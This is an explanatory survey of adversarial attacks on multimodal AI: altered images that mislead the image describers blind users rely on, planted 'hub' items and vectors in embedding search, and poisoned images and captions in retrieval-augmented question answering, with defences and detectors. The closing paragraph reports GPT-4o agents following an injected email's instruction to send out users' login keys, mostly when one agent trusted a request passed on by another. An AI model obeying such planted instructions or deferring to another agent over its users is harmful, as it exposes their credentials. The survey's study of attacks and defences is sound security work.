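*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use AI to describe images. The most popular accessibility tools were Be My AI, which 77% used to identify products, and Microsoft's Seeing AI, which 70% used. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that both tools had adopted large multi-modal models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 family by 2025.

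In models of this kind, the encoder usually produces a separate vector for each patch of the image, and the language model receives many of these vectors, whereas GPT-2 in ClipCap works from a single pooled vector. An attack that moves only the pooled vector may leave patch vectors that still represent the original scene, so GapAttack's captioning results may not carry over to current assistants.

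Attackers have adapted by matching patches as well. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, start from a target picture and alter the source image using several open encoders at once. They make the two images' pooled vectors more similar, then group each image's patch vectors into clusters and pair the clusters by similarity. Clusters without a good counterpart get less weight, because forcing a match could exploit quirks specific to one encoder. During optimisation they also vary the image's brightness and colour balance so that the changes don't depend on exact pixel values.

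Jia and colleagues never query the commercial models while preparing an image. In their experiments, the attack consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on both open and commercial models.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a coarse version of the target picture and restores its detail in stages, to avoid fitting fine texture too early. The attack also matches vectors from the encoders' intermediate layers, using only the 60% of patches that already resemble the target most. With the perturbation bounded at 16/255, it transferred better than seven earlier attacks to six open models and six commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7.

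Wang and colleagues scored an attack by having the commercial model describe both the altered image and the target picture, then having another language model rate how similar the two descriptions were. This score is close to what matters for a blind user because it compares the full descriptions, but it doesn't show that an attacker can dictate a particular sentence. The attack also needs a target picture, which an attacker who starts with a sentence could make with an image generator, as CrossFire does.

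Making a model give the attacker's chosen answer is harder than making it give a wrong one. With a perturbation bound of 8/255, *SGHA-Attack* (2026) fooled Claude 3.5 on 67% of images but produced the attacker's target on only 26%. An earlier method fooled it on 52% and produced the target on 7%. The difference matters less to a blind user than to the attacker, since any wrong description can mislead the user. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, found that attacks prepared in the default way transferred less well to commercial models than to open ones, so its commercial tests used several surrogate models and random changes to the input.

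These experiments tested the models themselves, not the assistants built on them. An assistant may resize or compress an image before sending it to the model, and it adds its own instructions. Either could weaken an attack. But an attacker who succeeds against a popular model may be able to affect several assistants at once.

The attacks also require control over the image file. When someone photographs a medicine bottle at home, the phone creates the file, so an attacker has no chance to alter it. Pictures in messages, social media posts and online shops are more exposed because other people supply them.

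### How blind users check descriptions

In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 people with visual impairments who used Be My AI. The tool sometimes invented details or misjudged people's age or gender. Participants checked its descriptions against sounds, their own judgement and their memory of a place, or asked a sighted person.

Most of these checks work better at home than online. A person holding a bottle can feel whether it is square or round, but touch and hearing can't help with a picture in a social media post. For that picture, the person can ask someone, try another tool, or consider whether the description makes sense in context.

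Context is a poor safeguard against wrong descriptions. In a 2017 study, *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues gave six blind or visually impaired Twitter users 14 posts with automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned participants about errors, but when a caption didn't fit a post, participants tended to invent a connection. In one post, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that America's best days were over. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick. One participant reasoned that the post would make sense if the skateboarder were an older man.

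MacLeod and colleagues ran an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people. Some heard captions that stressed the chance of being right ("I'm really confident that's…"), and others heard captions that stressed the chance of error ("There's a small chance I could be wrong, but…"). The second wording lowered average trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale when the caption clashed with the post, but made no difference when the caption fitted it. An attacker who both writes the post and alters the picture can choose a false description that fits, so this kind of warning would offer little protection.

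More recent users seem willing to rely on AI descriptions even when mistakes could be dangerous. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had 20 blind and low-vision people use a GPT-4o assistant for two weeks. In a first analysis of 60 uses by six of them, average trust was 3.75 out of 5, and participants asked about medicines and doses. In Garg and colleagues' survey, more than 45% of respondents said they mostly or almost always relied on AI alone to read medicine labels. More than half checked product descriptions with a sighted person "rarely" or less often. Privacy was a reason for some not to ask, and 56% preferred to use only AI when personal privacy mattered most.

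The harms in these studies come from accidental errors, and none of the studies reports a deliberate attack on a blind person's description tool. One of Garg and colleagues' respondents, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, used an assistant that confused canned pears with canned peaches. Another got the wrong names for medicines. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) warns that users who can't check a picture may act on a false caption, but it too is about models' ordinary mistakes.

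Those mistakes are common enough to hide an attack. Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people. The best model identified 98% of products in clear photographs, but only 75% in photographs with problems such as blur or bad framing, and 69% in those with several problems. A user who discovers a wrong description has good reason to blame the photograph or the model before suspecting that someone altered the image.

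### Comparing several descriptions

Some blind users already run the same picture through several tools and look for differences. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested whether software could make this easier. Fifteen blind and low-vision people each examined nine images and identified claims they considered unreliable. They heard a single description for three of the images and nine separate descriptions for another three, with three descriptions each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the remaining images, they heard a combined version that indicated where the nine descriptions agreed and disagreed.

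| What participants heard | Claims flagged per image | False or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined version | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

The combined version helped people find five times as many real problems as a single description did. It didn't make them indiscriminately suspicious, as about 11% of the claims they flagged were sound, compared with 21% when they heard one description. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description. The study was small and used deliberately difficult images, but the effect was large.

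When participants had only one description, they often judged it by its style. They most often flagged a claim because it lacked detail, and some distrusted hedging words like "appears". One participant considered a chart description very reliable because it had no such words, even though it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors in the study. When participants had several descriptions, disagreement between them was the reason for at least 94% of flags. One participant said that a summary of the points of agreement made her feel "pretty secure" about them.

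Comparing descriptions from several models works well when the models make different mistakes, but a transfer attack is designed to cause the same mistake in all of them. Suppose an altered image had a two-in-three chance of misleading each of three models. If those chances were independent, the image would mislead all three about 30% of the time and at least two of them about 74% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, because an image that misleads one model is more likely to mislead another. All three would then agree on the false description more than 30% of the time, but no more than 67%.

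If an attack made two of the three models describe the attacker's target, the third model's accurate description would look like the mistake. Chen and colleagues' participants were wary of details that only one or two descriptions mentioned, and one participant flagged a correct detail about a map for that reason. Asking the same model three times wouldn't show which description was right, because each answer would come from the same altered image and the same encoder. A second description is a much better check if it comes from a person or from a system that the attack doesn't affect.

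## One planted item that answers thousands of searches

The attacks described so far make a file resemble one chosen target. Someone who wants to spread an advert or a false story through a search service may prefer an item that appears whatever people search for. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) showed that an attacker can turn almost any image or sound into such an item, called an adversarial hub after the hubs that arise naturally in embedding searches.

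### Natural hubs

A natural hub is an unaltered item whose embedding happens to lie close to unusually many queries, including many unrelated to it. In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) counted how often text searches returned each video in several test collections. With every model they plotted, a few videos came up extremely often while others never appeared.

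Current CLIP models have the same problem. *TowerBridge* (2026) tested 21 of them and identified the roughly 5% of images that each model returned most often. In the median model, those images made up 28.1% of wrong text-to-image results.

Hubs tend to form near the middle of the queries. As with PTA's phrasings, the vector most similar to the queries on average points in the direction of their average embedding, c. If all the query embeddings have length 1, this vector's average similarity to them is ‖c‖, the length of c. The average similarity between two queries is about ‖c‖², which is smaller because ‖c‖ is less than 1. An item at the centre is therefore closer to a typical query than two typical queries are to each other. In ImageBind, two random captions have an average similarity of 0.219, so the centre's average similarity to captions should be about √0.219, or 0.47. Zhang and colleagues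 measured 0.454.

### Moving an image to the middle of the queries

The attacker starts with an image that shows what they want people to see and collects about 100 example queries. Unlike PTA's phrasings, these queries don't have to have anything in common. The attacker embeds the queries, scales each embedding to length 1 and takes the average. They then use projected gradient descent to find a small change to the image that brings its embedding as close as possible to that average. The attacker needs the encoder's parameters but doesn't need to know what else is in the collection.

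The main test used 5,000 MS-COCO photographs as the collection and their 25,000 captions as queries, with a perturbation bound of 16/255. The table gives average alignments in ImageBind.

| Embeddings compared | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| Queries and their own centre | 0.454 |
| Altered image and the queries | 0.392 |
| Photographs and their true captions | 0.311 |

The altered image gets close enough to the centre, without reaching it, to match a typical query better than the correct photograph does. One such image came first for 21,136 of the 25,000 searches, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

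Over 100 repetitions with different images and example queries, the hub came first in 85.1% of searches on average and reached the top ten in 99.0%. The correct photograph came first in 10.9% of searches, down from 48.4% without the hub. It still reached the top ten in 79.8%, compared with 81.0% before, because a single hub takes up only one place. Someone who scrolls through ten results would still usually find the right picture, with the attacker's image above it. To push out the correct results as well, an attacker would have to plant several hubs.

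The other encoders were vulnerable too. Hubs came first in 62.0% of searches on AudioCLIP, 84.4% on the vision transformer version of OpenCLIP and 97.6% on the ResNet version. Halving the perturbation bound to 8/255 reduced the rate on ImageBind to 62.8%, while doubling the bound to 32/255 raised the rate only to 90.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried aiming at the medoid, the real query nearest to the middle, instead of the average, where there is no real query. The success rate fell to 11.8%.

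Weak genuine matches also help attackers when the query is an image and the planted item is text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* describes an attack that planted text in a pool of 25,000 captions, and attributes the attack's success to the low similarity between images and their correct captions. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai looked for single texts that match many unrelated images. Such texts could also distort automatic scores of caption quality.

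The 85.1% figure assumes that the attacker has a sample of the real queries. When the team took the example queries from other datasets, the hubs did much worse on MS-COCO searches. Captions of short videos produced a hub that ranked first in 35.8% of searches and in the top ten in 76.8%. With captions of sounds, the figures were 10.6% and 41.9%, and with descriptions of birds they were 4.8% and 23.0%. An attacker who can only roughly guess what users search for can still do harm, but how much depends heavily on how close the guess is.

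### Sounds, and searches that start from an image

In one example, searches for "A classical concert", "Soothing jazz tunes" and "Funky disco beats" returned a slightly altered recording of a barking dog. Across a collection of 816 sound clips, an altered clip came first in 52.2% of text searches on ImageBind and 58.0% on AudioCLIP. The encoders were already poor at this task before the attack. ImageBind put the correct clip first only 10.6% of the time, so the altered clip had only weak matches to outrank.

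Searches that use one image to find others were harder to take over. Zhang and colleagues searched a collection of 200 bird photographs, using 5,724 other bird photographs as queries. On ImageBind, a hub came first in 5.5% of searches but reached the top ten in 87.7%. The top-ten figure is less alarming than it looks, because ten results are 5% of such a small collection and every query shows a bird.

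The team conjectures that the modality gap explains why the hub ranks ahead in text searches but not in image searches. In ImageBind, two random images have an average similarity of 0.292, while a random image and a random text average only 0.014. In a text search, the other images all lie far from the query, so the hub's alignment with the query puts it ahead. In an image search, the other images are already close to the query, so the same alignment is no longer enough. This explanation fits the similarities the team measured.

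### Hubs for one topic

An item that appears in every search is easy to notice, so an attacker can instead make a concept-specific hub, which appears mainly in searches about one subject. The attacker makes it by averaging only queries about that subject. Zhang and colleagues chose those queries in two ways. For word-based hubs, they used captions containing a particular word. For cluster-based hubs, they used groups of captions with similar embeddings, which can share a theme without sharing any words, as "mountain hiking" and "camping" do.

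Word-based hubs came first in 28.6% of the searches they targeted and 0.2% of searches overall. Cluster-based hubs came first in 100% of targeted searches, probably because a cluster's members lie close together and their average represents all of them well. But they also came first in 8.6% of unrelated searches. The team had divided 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters, so a cluster-based hub targeted an average of 25 captions but also came first for more than 2,000 others.

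The word-based test also favored the attacker, who built hubs from every caption containing the word, including those later used as test searches. Another experiment avoided this overlap by building hubs from other datasets' captions and testing them on MS-COCO captions about the same subject. Cluster-based hubs still came first in 71.6% to 96.7% of targeted searches, depending on the dataset, much more often than universal hubs built from other datasets' queries. An attacker targeting one subject can predict what people will type more easily than one who wants to appear in every search.

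### Attackers without the encoder's parameters

To test transfer attacks, Zhang and colleagues prepared each hub on three of their four encoders and tried it on the fourth. Hubs ranked first in about 76% of searches on ImageBind and on the OpenCLIP vision transformer, which are closely related models. On AudioCLIP and the OpenCLIP ResNet, they ranked first in 0.2% of searches or less.

That last result is surprising, since AudioCLIP and the ResNet are also related, and altered images had transferred between them about 90% of the time in the illusions experiments. But each of those images only had to match one target better than it matched other labels. A hub has to rank above 5,000 photographs for thousands of different queries, so a small error in its position matters more. The team found that the transferred hubs did move towards the centre of the queries on the new encoder, but not far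 enough.

Attacks that only queried the encoder were weak in every case. After up to 100,000 queries per hub, the hubs ranked first in 0.7% to 5.0% of searches and in the top ten in 15% to 23%.

In the test closest to a commercial product, the team attacked an example application from Pinecone, which sells a vector database. The application finds images similar to one the user supplies, using a variant of CLIP that the attacker couldn't inspect. Hubs prepared on OpenCLIP came first in 7.5% of searches and reached the top five in 31.7%. The collection was again the 200 bird photographs, so an image picked at random would reach the top five about 2.5% of the time. A hub can therefore work on someone else's application without access to its encoder, though the team didn't test a customer's live service with millions of images. The test also used the kind of search in which hubs are least effective.

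### Correcting scores with a bank of queries

Engineers already had ways to reduce natural hubs. Querybank normalisation, from Bogolin and colleagues, keeps a bank of typical queries and measures how similar each stored item is to them. It then lowers the scores of items that are similar to everything:

score of item j = exp(β sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(β pᵢⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the item's similarity to the new query, pᵢⱼ is its similarity to the i-th query in the bank, and β sets the strength of the correction. If an item has the same similarity p to every query in the bank, its score depends only on sⱼ − p. With the averages from ImageBind, a hub has a similarity of about 0.39 to both the new query and the bank, a difference of zero. The correct photograph has similarities of about 0.31 and 0.01, a difference of 0.30, so it ranks well above the hub.

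Earlier methods of this kind could make searches worse than no correction if the query bank didn't suit the collection. Bogolin and colleagues reduced that risk by applying the correction only when the top result had also ranked highly for at least one query in the bank.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method against their hubs on ImageBind.

| Hub | Searches | First place, no defence | First place, with normalisation |
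|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Word-based | On the topic | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Word-based | Others | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Cluster-based | On the topic | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Cluster-based | Others | 8.6% | 0.1% |

Normalisation removed universal hubs from first place, but they still reached the top ten in 12.2% of searches. It did little against hubs aimed at one topic, because few queries in a general bank resemble the ones the attacker targeted. It also made cluster-based hubs harder to notice, because it removed nearly all their first-place rankings in unrelated searches but left most of those in the targeted searches. They still reached the top ten in 7.6% of unrelated searches, down from 18.4%.

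On a collection without planted hubs, normalisation slightly improved search, which is unusual for a defence. The correct photograph ranked first in 49.9% of searches, up from 48.4%. Common image transformations, by contrast, reduced that share by an average of 14.1%.

The bank has to represent what users search for, which for a large service could take millions of queries or more. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) found that a related correction worked much less well when its bank came from a different dataset than the searches. The service also has to update its measurements when the collection changes. If it updates them only occasionally, a new hub can appear in results until the next update. With a variant that runs over 100 times faster, universal hubs returned to the top ten for 45.2% of searches. None of these hubs was designed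 to pass the defence, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

### Planting vectors instead of files

An attacker who can write to the database doesn't have to alter a file. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the Black-Hole Attack on text collections. In this attack, the attacker inserts vectors at the centre of the stored embeddings, then attaches harmful text to them.

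If points are scattered independently with total variance m, the average squared distance between two of them is 2m, but the average squared distance from a point to the centre is only about m. In a space with many dimensions, distances stay close to these averages, so the centre is usually closer to a point than any other point is. Hardly any real embeddings lie near the centre to outrank an item planted there.

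The effect weakens in a large database, where most points have at least one unusually close neighbour. Li and colleagues therefore divided the database into more than 3,000 clusters and planted vectors at the centre of each. With planted vectors equal to 1% of the database, those at a single centre filled about 30% of the top-ten places. Vectors planted at the cluster centres filled 30% to 77%, depending on the text collection and the encoder, and at least one planted vector appeared in the top ten for 46% to 94% of searches.

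One per cent of a collection of nine million passages is about 90,000 vectors, whereas the image attack needed one photograph. An upload limit would stop an ordinary user from adding 90,000 vectors, so an attack that needs so many suits someone who has broken into the database or who distributes a ready-made one.

Distributing a planted vector may be fairly easy, because developers often download public datasets that already contain embeddings. Li and colleagues didn't need to run the encoder to plant vectors in three such datasets, including one with embeddings from OpenAI. The planted vectors took 71% to 76% of the top-ten places.

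Another version of the attack works without the stored vectors or the users' queries. The attacker embeds questions from public datasets with the same encoder, groups them into clusters, and plants a vector at the centre of each cluster. This captured more than 30% of top-ten places on 10 of 14 collections, and on six collections it did better than copying the victim's own data. It works because questions from different sources lie near each other and somewhat apart from the documents that answer them, a separation similar to the modality gap. Few documents are therefore as close to a user's question as the planted vectors are. On the four collections where the attack did badly, questions and documents overlapped almost completely.

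Methods for reducing natural hubs involved a trade-off between security and search quality. On one collection, the best compromise cut the planted vectors' share of top-ten places to 1.7%, but the search then found only 58.7% of the results it should have. Another method kept search quality at 86%, but the planted vectors still held 83% of the top-ten places.

Li and colleagues also tried using a sample of stored documents as test queries and deleting any vector that came up unusually often. This cut the planted share from 77.0% to 7.1% for the version of the attack that copies the victim's data, but only from 93.4% to 91.9% on the same collection for the version built from public questions. Test queries drawn from the documents rarely come near vectors planted among the questions.

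A simpler check, re-embedding the text and comparing the vectors, might catch both versions, because a planted vector isn't the embedding of the text attached to it. Li and colleagues note that re-embedding the whole collection removes the planted vectors, but consider it too expensive to do often. A developer who only wanted to check whether a downloaded dataset was safe could re-embed a random sample with the same encoder. If 1% of the vectors were planted, a sample of 500 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. The check wouldn't catch an altered photograph, because its vector is the one the encoder produces for it.

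### Scanning an index for hubs

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a free scanner that a team mostly from Cisco released in February 2026. It works with several common vector databases, including Pinecone. The scanner runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears near the top of the results, giving more weight to higher ranks. It then checks whether the item appears for unrelated topics and whether it still appears when the queries change slightly. If the database records the modality of queries and items, the scanner can also look for images that come up too often in text searches, or the reverse.

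In collections of about 5,000 images with ten planted hubs, nine of the scanner's ten most suspicious items were hubs, and the top twenty included all ten. Hubs aimed at one topic were harder to detect. When the collection also contained 15 harmless items that were popular everywhere, those took all the top places and the scan found none of the planted hubs. It found all ten once the operators limited the sample queries to the right topic. In practice, operators would have to check every topic an attacker might choose.

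The team also scanned a million web passages to see how often ordinary items would raise an alarm. None of the flagged passages scored above 10, while planted hubs had scored 13 to 17. But those hubs came from the much smaller test collections, and the team had built them directly as vectors. An altered photograph can't reach the ideal position exactly, so it would probably stand out less. The hubs were also built without knowledge of the scanner. Chang, Habler and Narajala, in *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised*, recommend examining flagged documents for malicious content, since a high score alone doesn't prove an attack.

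A periodic scan leaves new hubs in place until its next run. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, instead test each item before it enters the index. Their system stores 5,571 sample queries and calculates how many would return the new item in their top ten results. If that number exceeds a threshold, the system quarantines the item. The check added about 3% to the time it takes to store a document, which suggests that keeping a query bank up to date needn't be as demanding as Zhang and colleagues feared, provided the bank is a manageable size.

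In a collection of 100,000 text documents, the check caught every universal hub that Pathak and Sharma built as a vector and an average of 91% of hubs made from actual strings of words. The Cisco scanner did equally well on the vectors. A hub in a narrow topic with few sample queries could still get past both the basic check and a version that examined each topic separately.

Pathak and Sharma did not test images, but the earlier figures suggest what such a count would show. In a collection of 5,000 photographs, an average item reaches the top ten in 0.2% of searches. Cluster-based hubs did so in 18.4%, about 90 times the average, which should be easy to detect. Word-based hubs did so in only 0.7%, three to four times the average. The threshold in the text experiments was seven times the average for that collection, so word-based hubs would fall below a comparable threshold and go undetected.

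Lowering the threshold would quarantine more harmless items, and the check already stopped 86% of natural hubs, which look the same as planted ones by its measure. Pathak and Sharma suggest deciding such cases by where the item came from, which is difficult for a service that accepts uploads from strangers.

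## Poisoned images in the collections that answer questions

In multi-modal RAG, a language model answers questions using images and captions that an embedding search finds. Users often see only the answer, so a planted image can mislead them and they have no chance to notice that it looks wrong.

### Two conditions for a planted item

Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-PoisonRAG*, tested attacks on a pipeline with three stages:

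1. A CLIP model embeds the question and ranks the stored images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to the question's.
2. A model that accepts both images and text examines the top five and keeps those it judges most relevant. This stage, called reranking, is optional.
3. A model of the same kind writes an answer from the question and the remaining images and captions.

A planted item has to meet two conditions. First, the search has to return it. If the search returns k items, the planted one must score higher than the k-th best genuine item. Second, it has to change the answer. The overall success rate is the product of two shares:

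P(success) = P(search returns the item) × P(answer changes, given that it does)

The search can return a poisoned item without the model giving the attacker's answer. In one test, Ha and colleagues attached false captions to copies of the genuine images. The search returned a copy for 43.2% of questions, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 4.8% of questions, probably because the copied image still showed the correct answer. When they used blank images instead, the search never returned them, because it ranked items by their images alone.

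### A text question and a fake photograph

One test question was what colour dress the singer Jennie wore to the 2023 Met Gala, and the right answer was black. The attacker chooses a false answer, such as white, then uses a language model to write a matching caption and an image generator to illustrate it. This requires no knowledge of the system. In a stronger version, the attacker also has the search encoder's parameters and slightly alters the fake image to bring its embedding closer to the question's.

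Ha and colleagues used 125 questions from the MultimodalQA benchmark that their models couldn't answer without the collection, and planted one image–caption pair in the collection for each question. The collection consisted of the benchmark's images, a few hundred at most. The table shows results for the open model LLaVA when it was given only the top search result.

| Share of questions | No attack | Fake image | Fake image, also altered |
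|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the right image | 83.2% | 53.6% | 8.8% |
| Search returned the planted image | – | 36.0% | 88.8% |
| Model gave the right answer | 59.2% | 41.6% | 11.2% |
| Model gave the attacker's answer | – | 22.4% | 56.8% |

Dividing the last row by the second suggests that, once retrieved, a planted image changed the answer about 62% of the time without the alteration and 64% with it. The alteration helped almost entirely by getting the image into the results.

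Reranking made the alteration less useful. When LLaVA chose one image from the top five, the altered fakes were selected for 60.8% of questions, compared with 88.8% without reranking. But a reranker selects images that seem relevant, so it can also select a convincing fake. Reranking raised the rate for unaltered fakes from 36.0% to 43.2%, and to 55.2% when LLaVA could also read the captions.

Passing a second image to the model can also make the attack less effective. On WebQA, another benchmark, the system passed two images to the answering model. The altered fake was one of them for 99.8% of questions, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 23.0%. Ha and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the genuine image that often appeared beside the fake.

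The team also planted images designed to be retrieved for every question, like the hubs described earlier. Five of them reduced the share of correct answers on MultimodalQA from 59.2% to 8.8%. When the attacker had access to every model in the pipeline, a single image reduced correct answers on WebQA from 26.0% to 0.4%. That version worked poorly when the reranker and answering model differed from the ones used to make the image, lowering correct answers on MultimodalQA only from 49.6% to 47.2%. These images also started as random noise, so someone browsing the collection would probably notice them.

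None of the defences in the paper worked well. Rewording the question before the search made little difference. A filter that checked whether captions matched their images caught nothing. A combined check for odd text and altered pixels, set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine items, caught 10.4% of the unaltered fakes and 7.2% of the altered ones. It caught at most 4.0% of the images designed to appear for every question, a lower rate than for genuine items.

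*PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacked systems in which the user supplies an image, and changed the answer to a target query by planting one item in the collection. *One Pic Is All It Takes* (Shereen and colleagues, 2026) attacked systems that search documents stored as page images. Its attacks could target one question or disrupt the answers to all questions, but the systems resisted the broader attack when the attacker lacked access to the models' internals.

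### Changing only the caption

A shop or news archive may control its images carefully but let many people edit the captions. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, showed that this can be enough. False captions alone failed against Ha and colleagues' pipeline because it ranked items by image. Edemacu and Shokri attacked systems that rank by both:

score = α cos(question, image) + (1 − α) cos(question, caption)

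The weight α sets how much the image counts. The attacker leaves the image unchanged, which keeps the first term fixed, and tries to raise the second by changing the caption. They generate many captions that contain a false claim, discard those that match the image too poorly, and keep the one closest to the question. They don't need access to the system's models.

With CLIP as the search encoder and LLaVA writing the answers, one false caption per question had these effects:

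| Share of questions | MultimodalQA, before | MultimodalQA, after | WebQA, before | WebQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned right evidence | 96.5% | 57.4% | 66.1% | 52.8% |
| Search returned the false caption | – | 40.4% | – | 89.1% |
| Model gave the right answer | 59.6% | 41.3% | 38.3% | 7.9% |

The paper's highest success rate, about 91%, is less informative. It comes from a test with SigLIP, another image–text encoder, which found the right evidence for only 15.2% of questions before the attack, so the false captions had little to outrank. The measure also counts an attack as successful whenever the answer appears in the false caption, even if the search didn't return that caption. In one WebQA test, the search returned the false caption for 11.4% of questions, but the measured success rate was 25.4%, so some of the matches were probably coincidences.

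Rewording the questions barely affected the attack. With CLIP on MultimodalQA, the search returned the false caption for 40.9% of reworded questions. Comparing each caption with its image didn't expose the false ones, because false and genuine captions had nearly the same range of similarity to their images. The attack had already discarded captions that would fail such a check.

### Changing only the image

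*FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers the reverse case, in which the service writes its own captions and the attacker can only submit images. The attacker tries to fill the search results with irrelevant items so that the model lacks the evidence it needs, rather than steer it to a chosen false answer.

In the main test, each query combined a photograph with a question about it. The system added the embeddings of the photograph and the question, did the same for each stored image and its caption, and compared the sums. The attacker starts with unrelated images and alters them until their embeddings score higher than the best genuine item by a set margin. The attacker needs this margin because the service will later add the embedding of an accurate caption that is irrelevant to the query, which lowers the score.

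The attack is also designed to keep the service's captions unchanged. In the main tests, 89.8% of the altered images received exactly the same caption as the original. A check that compares images with their captions would find little, since the captions are usually true.

Ju and colleagues planted three images per question in a collection of 481,782 items, and the search returned three results per question. The share of correct answers, averaged over three search encoders and four answering models, fell from 30.4% to 17.2%. The models answered 17.4% correctly without any search, so the attack removed the whole benefit of the collection.

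The paper's average success rate of 77.6% is based only on questions that a model answered wrongly without the search and correctly with it. Between 35 and 262 of the 1,000 questions met that condition, depending on the models and how the answers were marked.

A single altered image ranked first for 72% to 98% of questions, depending on the search encoder. Unaltered versions never reached the top three. But one altered image was often not enough to change the answer. In a test that ranked items by image alone, the attack succeeded 22.8% of the time with one planted image and 95.2% with three, although at least one planted image always reached the top three. The planted items don't contain a false answer, so they have to displace the items that contain the right one.

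*Vis-Poison* (2026) describes a different attack that changes only the image. The attacker edits the visible content of a relevant image so that it supports a chosen false answer. This gives more control over the answer, but works only if an image can show that answer. Ju and colleagues found that 801 of their 1,000 questions were about facts an image cannot show, such as when a building was constructed.

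Several defences weakened FAIRP without stopping it. Searching with four wordings of each question and combining the results reduced the average success rate from 77.6% to 60.1%. Of 100 successful attacks, 93 still worked after the images were compressed as JPEGs, 95 after blurring and 96 after slight cropping. Shrinking the images by 10% and enlarging them again had more effect, but 74 attacks still worked. The attacker had not prepared the images for any of this processing.

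### Medical questions the attacker has not seen

The attacks on individual questions assume that the attacker knows what the user will ask. Yang, Zheng and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). In the systems they attacked, the user submits a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, and the search returns similar images with their reports.

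Medical images of the same kind look similar, so their embeddings form dense clusters. The attacker obtains a sample of the collection, possibly through the system's own answers, and divides it into 40 clusters. For each cluster, the attacker alters one image to move its embedding towards the average embedding of the 50 images nearest the cluster's centre, keeping the change within a perturbation bound of 16/255. The embedding of a new patient's image is likely to fall near one of these centres.

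The attacker also rewrites the reports. Language models tend to correct obvious medical errors, so the attacker exploits real uncertainty instead. The false reports overstate or understate severity, suggest a disease that looks similar, or change the advice on follow-up. Two doctoral students in medicine tried to find the false reports in a set of 200. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.09 when the set contained two false reports and 0.49 when it contained 20.

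The 40 planted items made up less than 1% of each collection, so each collection must have held more than 4,000 items. When the search used CLIP on one set of chest X-rays, it returned a planted item first for 32.6% of queries and among the top five for 75.9%. Across all tasks and models, performance fell by an average of 8.78% when the system used only the top result.

That average includes many queries for which the search returned no planted item. For example, GPT-5 scored 81.2% on multiple-choice questions about one set of X-rays before the attack, on a scale where guessing scores zero. After the attack, it scored 70.3% with CLIP as the search encoder, but only 44.4% on the questions for which the search had returned a planted item.

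When Yang and colleagues kept the altered images but restored their genuine reports, performance largely recovered. FAIRP did much more damage with true captions, probably because a genuine report on a similar X-ray is still useful evidence, whereas FAIRP's images are unrelated to the question.

Yang and colleagues tested seven filters and concluded that the attack remained effective against all of them. Most barely changed how often the search returned a planted item, but discarding items whose image and text didn't match reduced the share of queries with a planted item in the top five from 75.9% to 57.9%.

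### How far the retrieval problem extends

The first condition is often the harder one for an attacker to meet. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* tested it on 11 text datasets, using 100 questions and one planted document per question. Ordinary malicious documents never reached the top five results. The attack therefore adds a short string of tokens that serves only to get the document retrieved. The attacker finds this string by querying the embedding model and doesn't need its parameters.

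On seven of the datasets, adding a string of five to ten tokens put the planted document in the top five results almost every time. On two of the harder datasets, it took about 15 tokens to reach a success rate that was typically above 80%. The comparison of eight embedding models used one dataset of financial questions, and the attack was nearly perfect on every model, including those from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. Preparing a string for one question cost $0.21 with OpenAI's model. A few added tokens also gave near-perfect recall in the test that used images to search for captions.

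Whether a retrieved document does harm depends on the rest of the system. In a test on email search, one planted message contained instructions to run a program that would send out the user's private login keys. A single GPT-4o agent followed these instructions in 2% to 4% of runs, while a system of several GPT-4o agents did so in up to 80%. The paper suggests that the agent running the program never saw the original message and trusted the request because it came from another agent.

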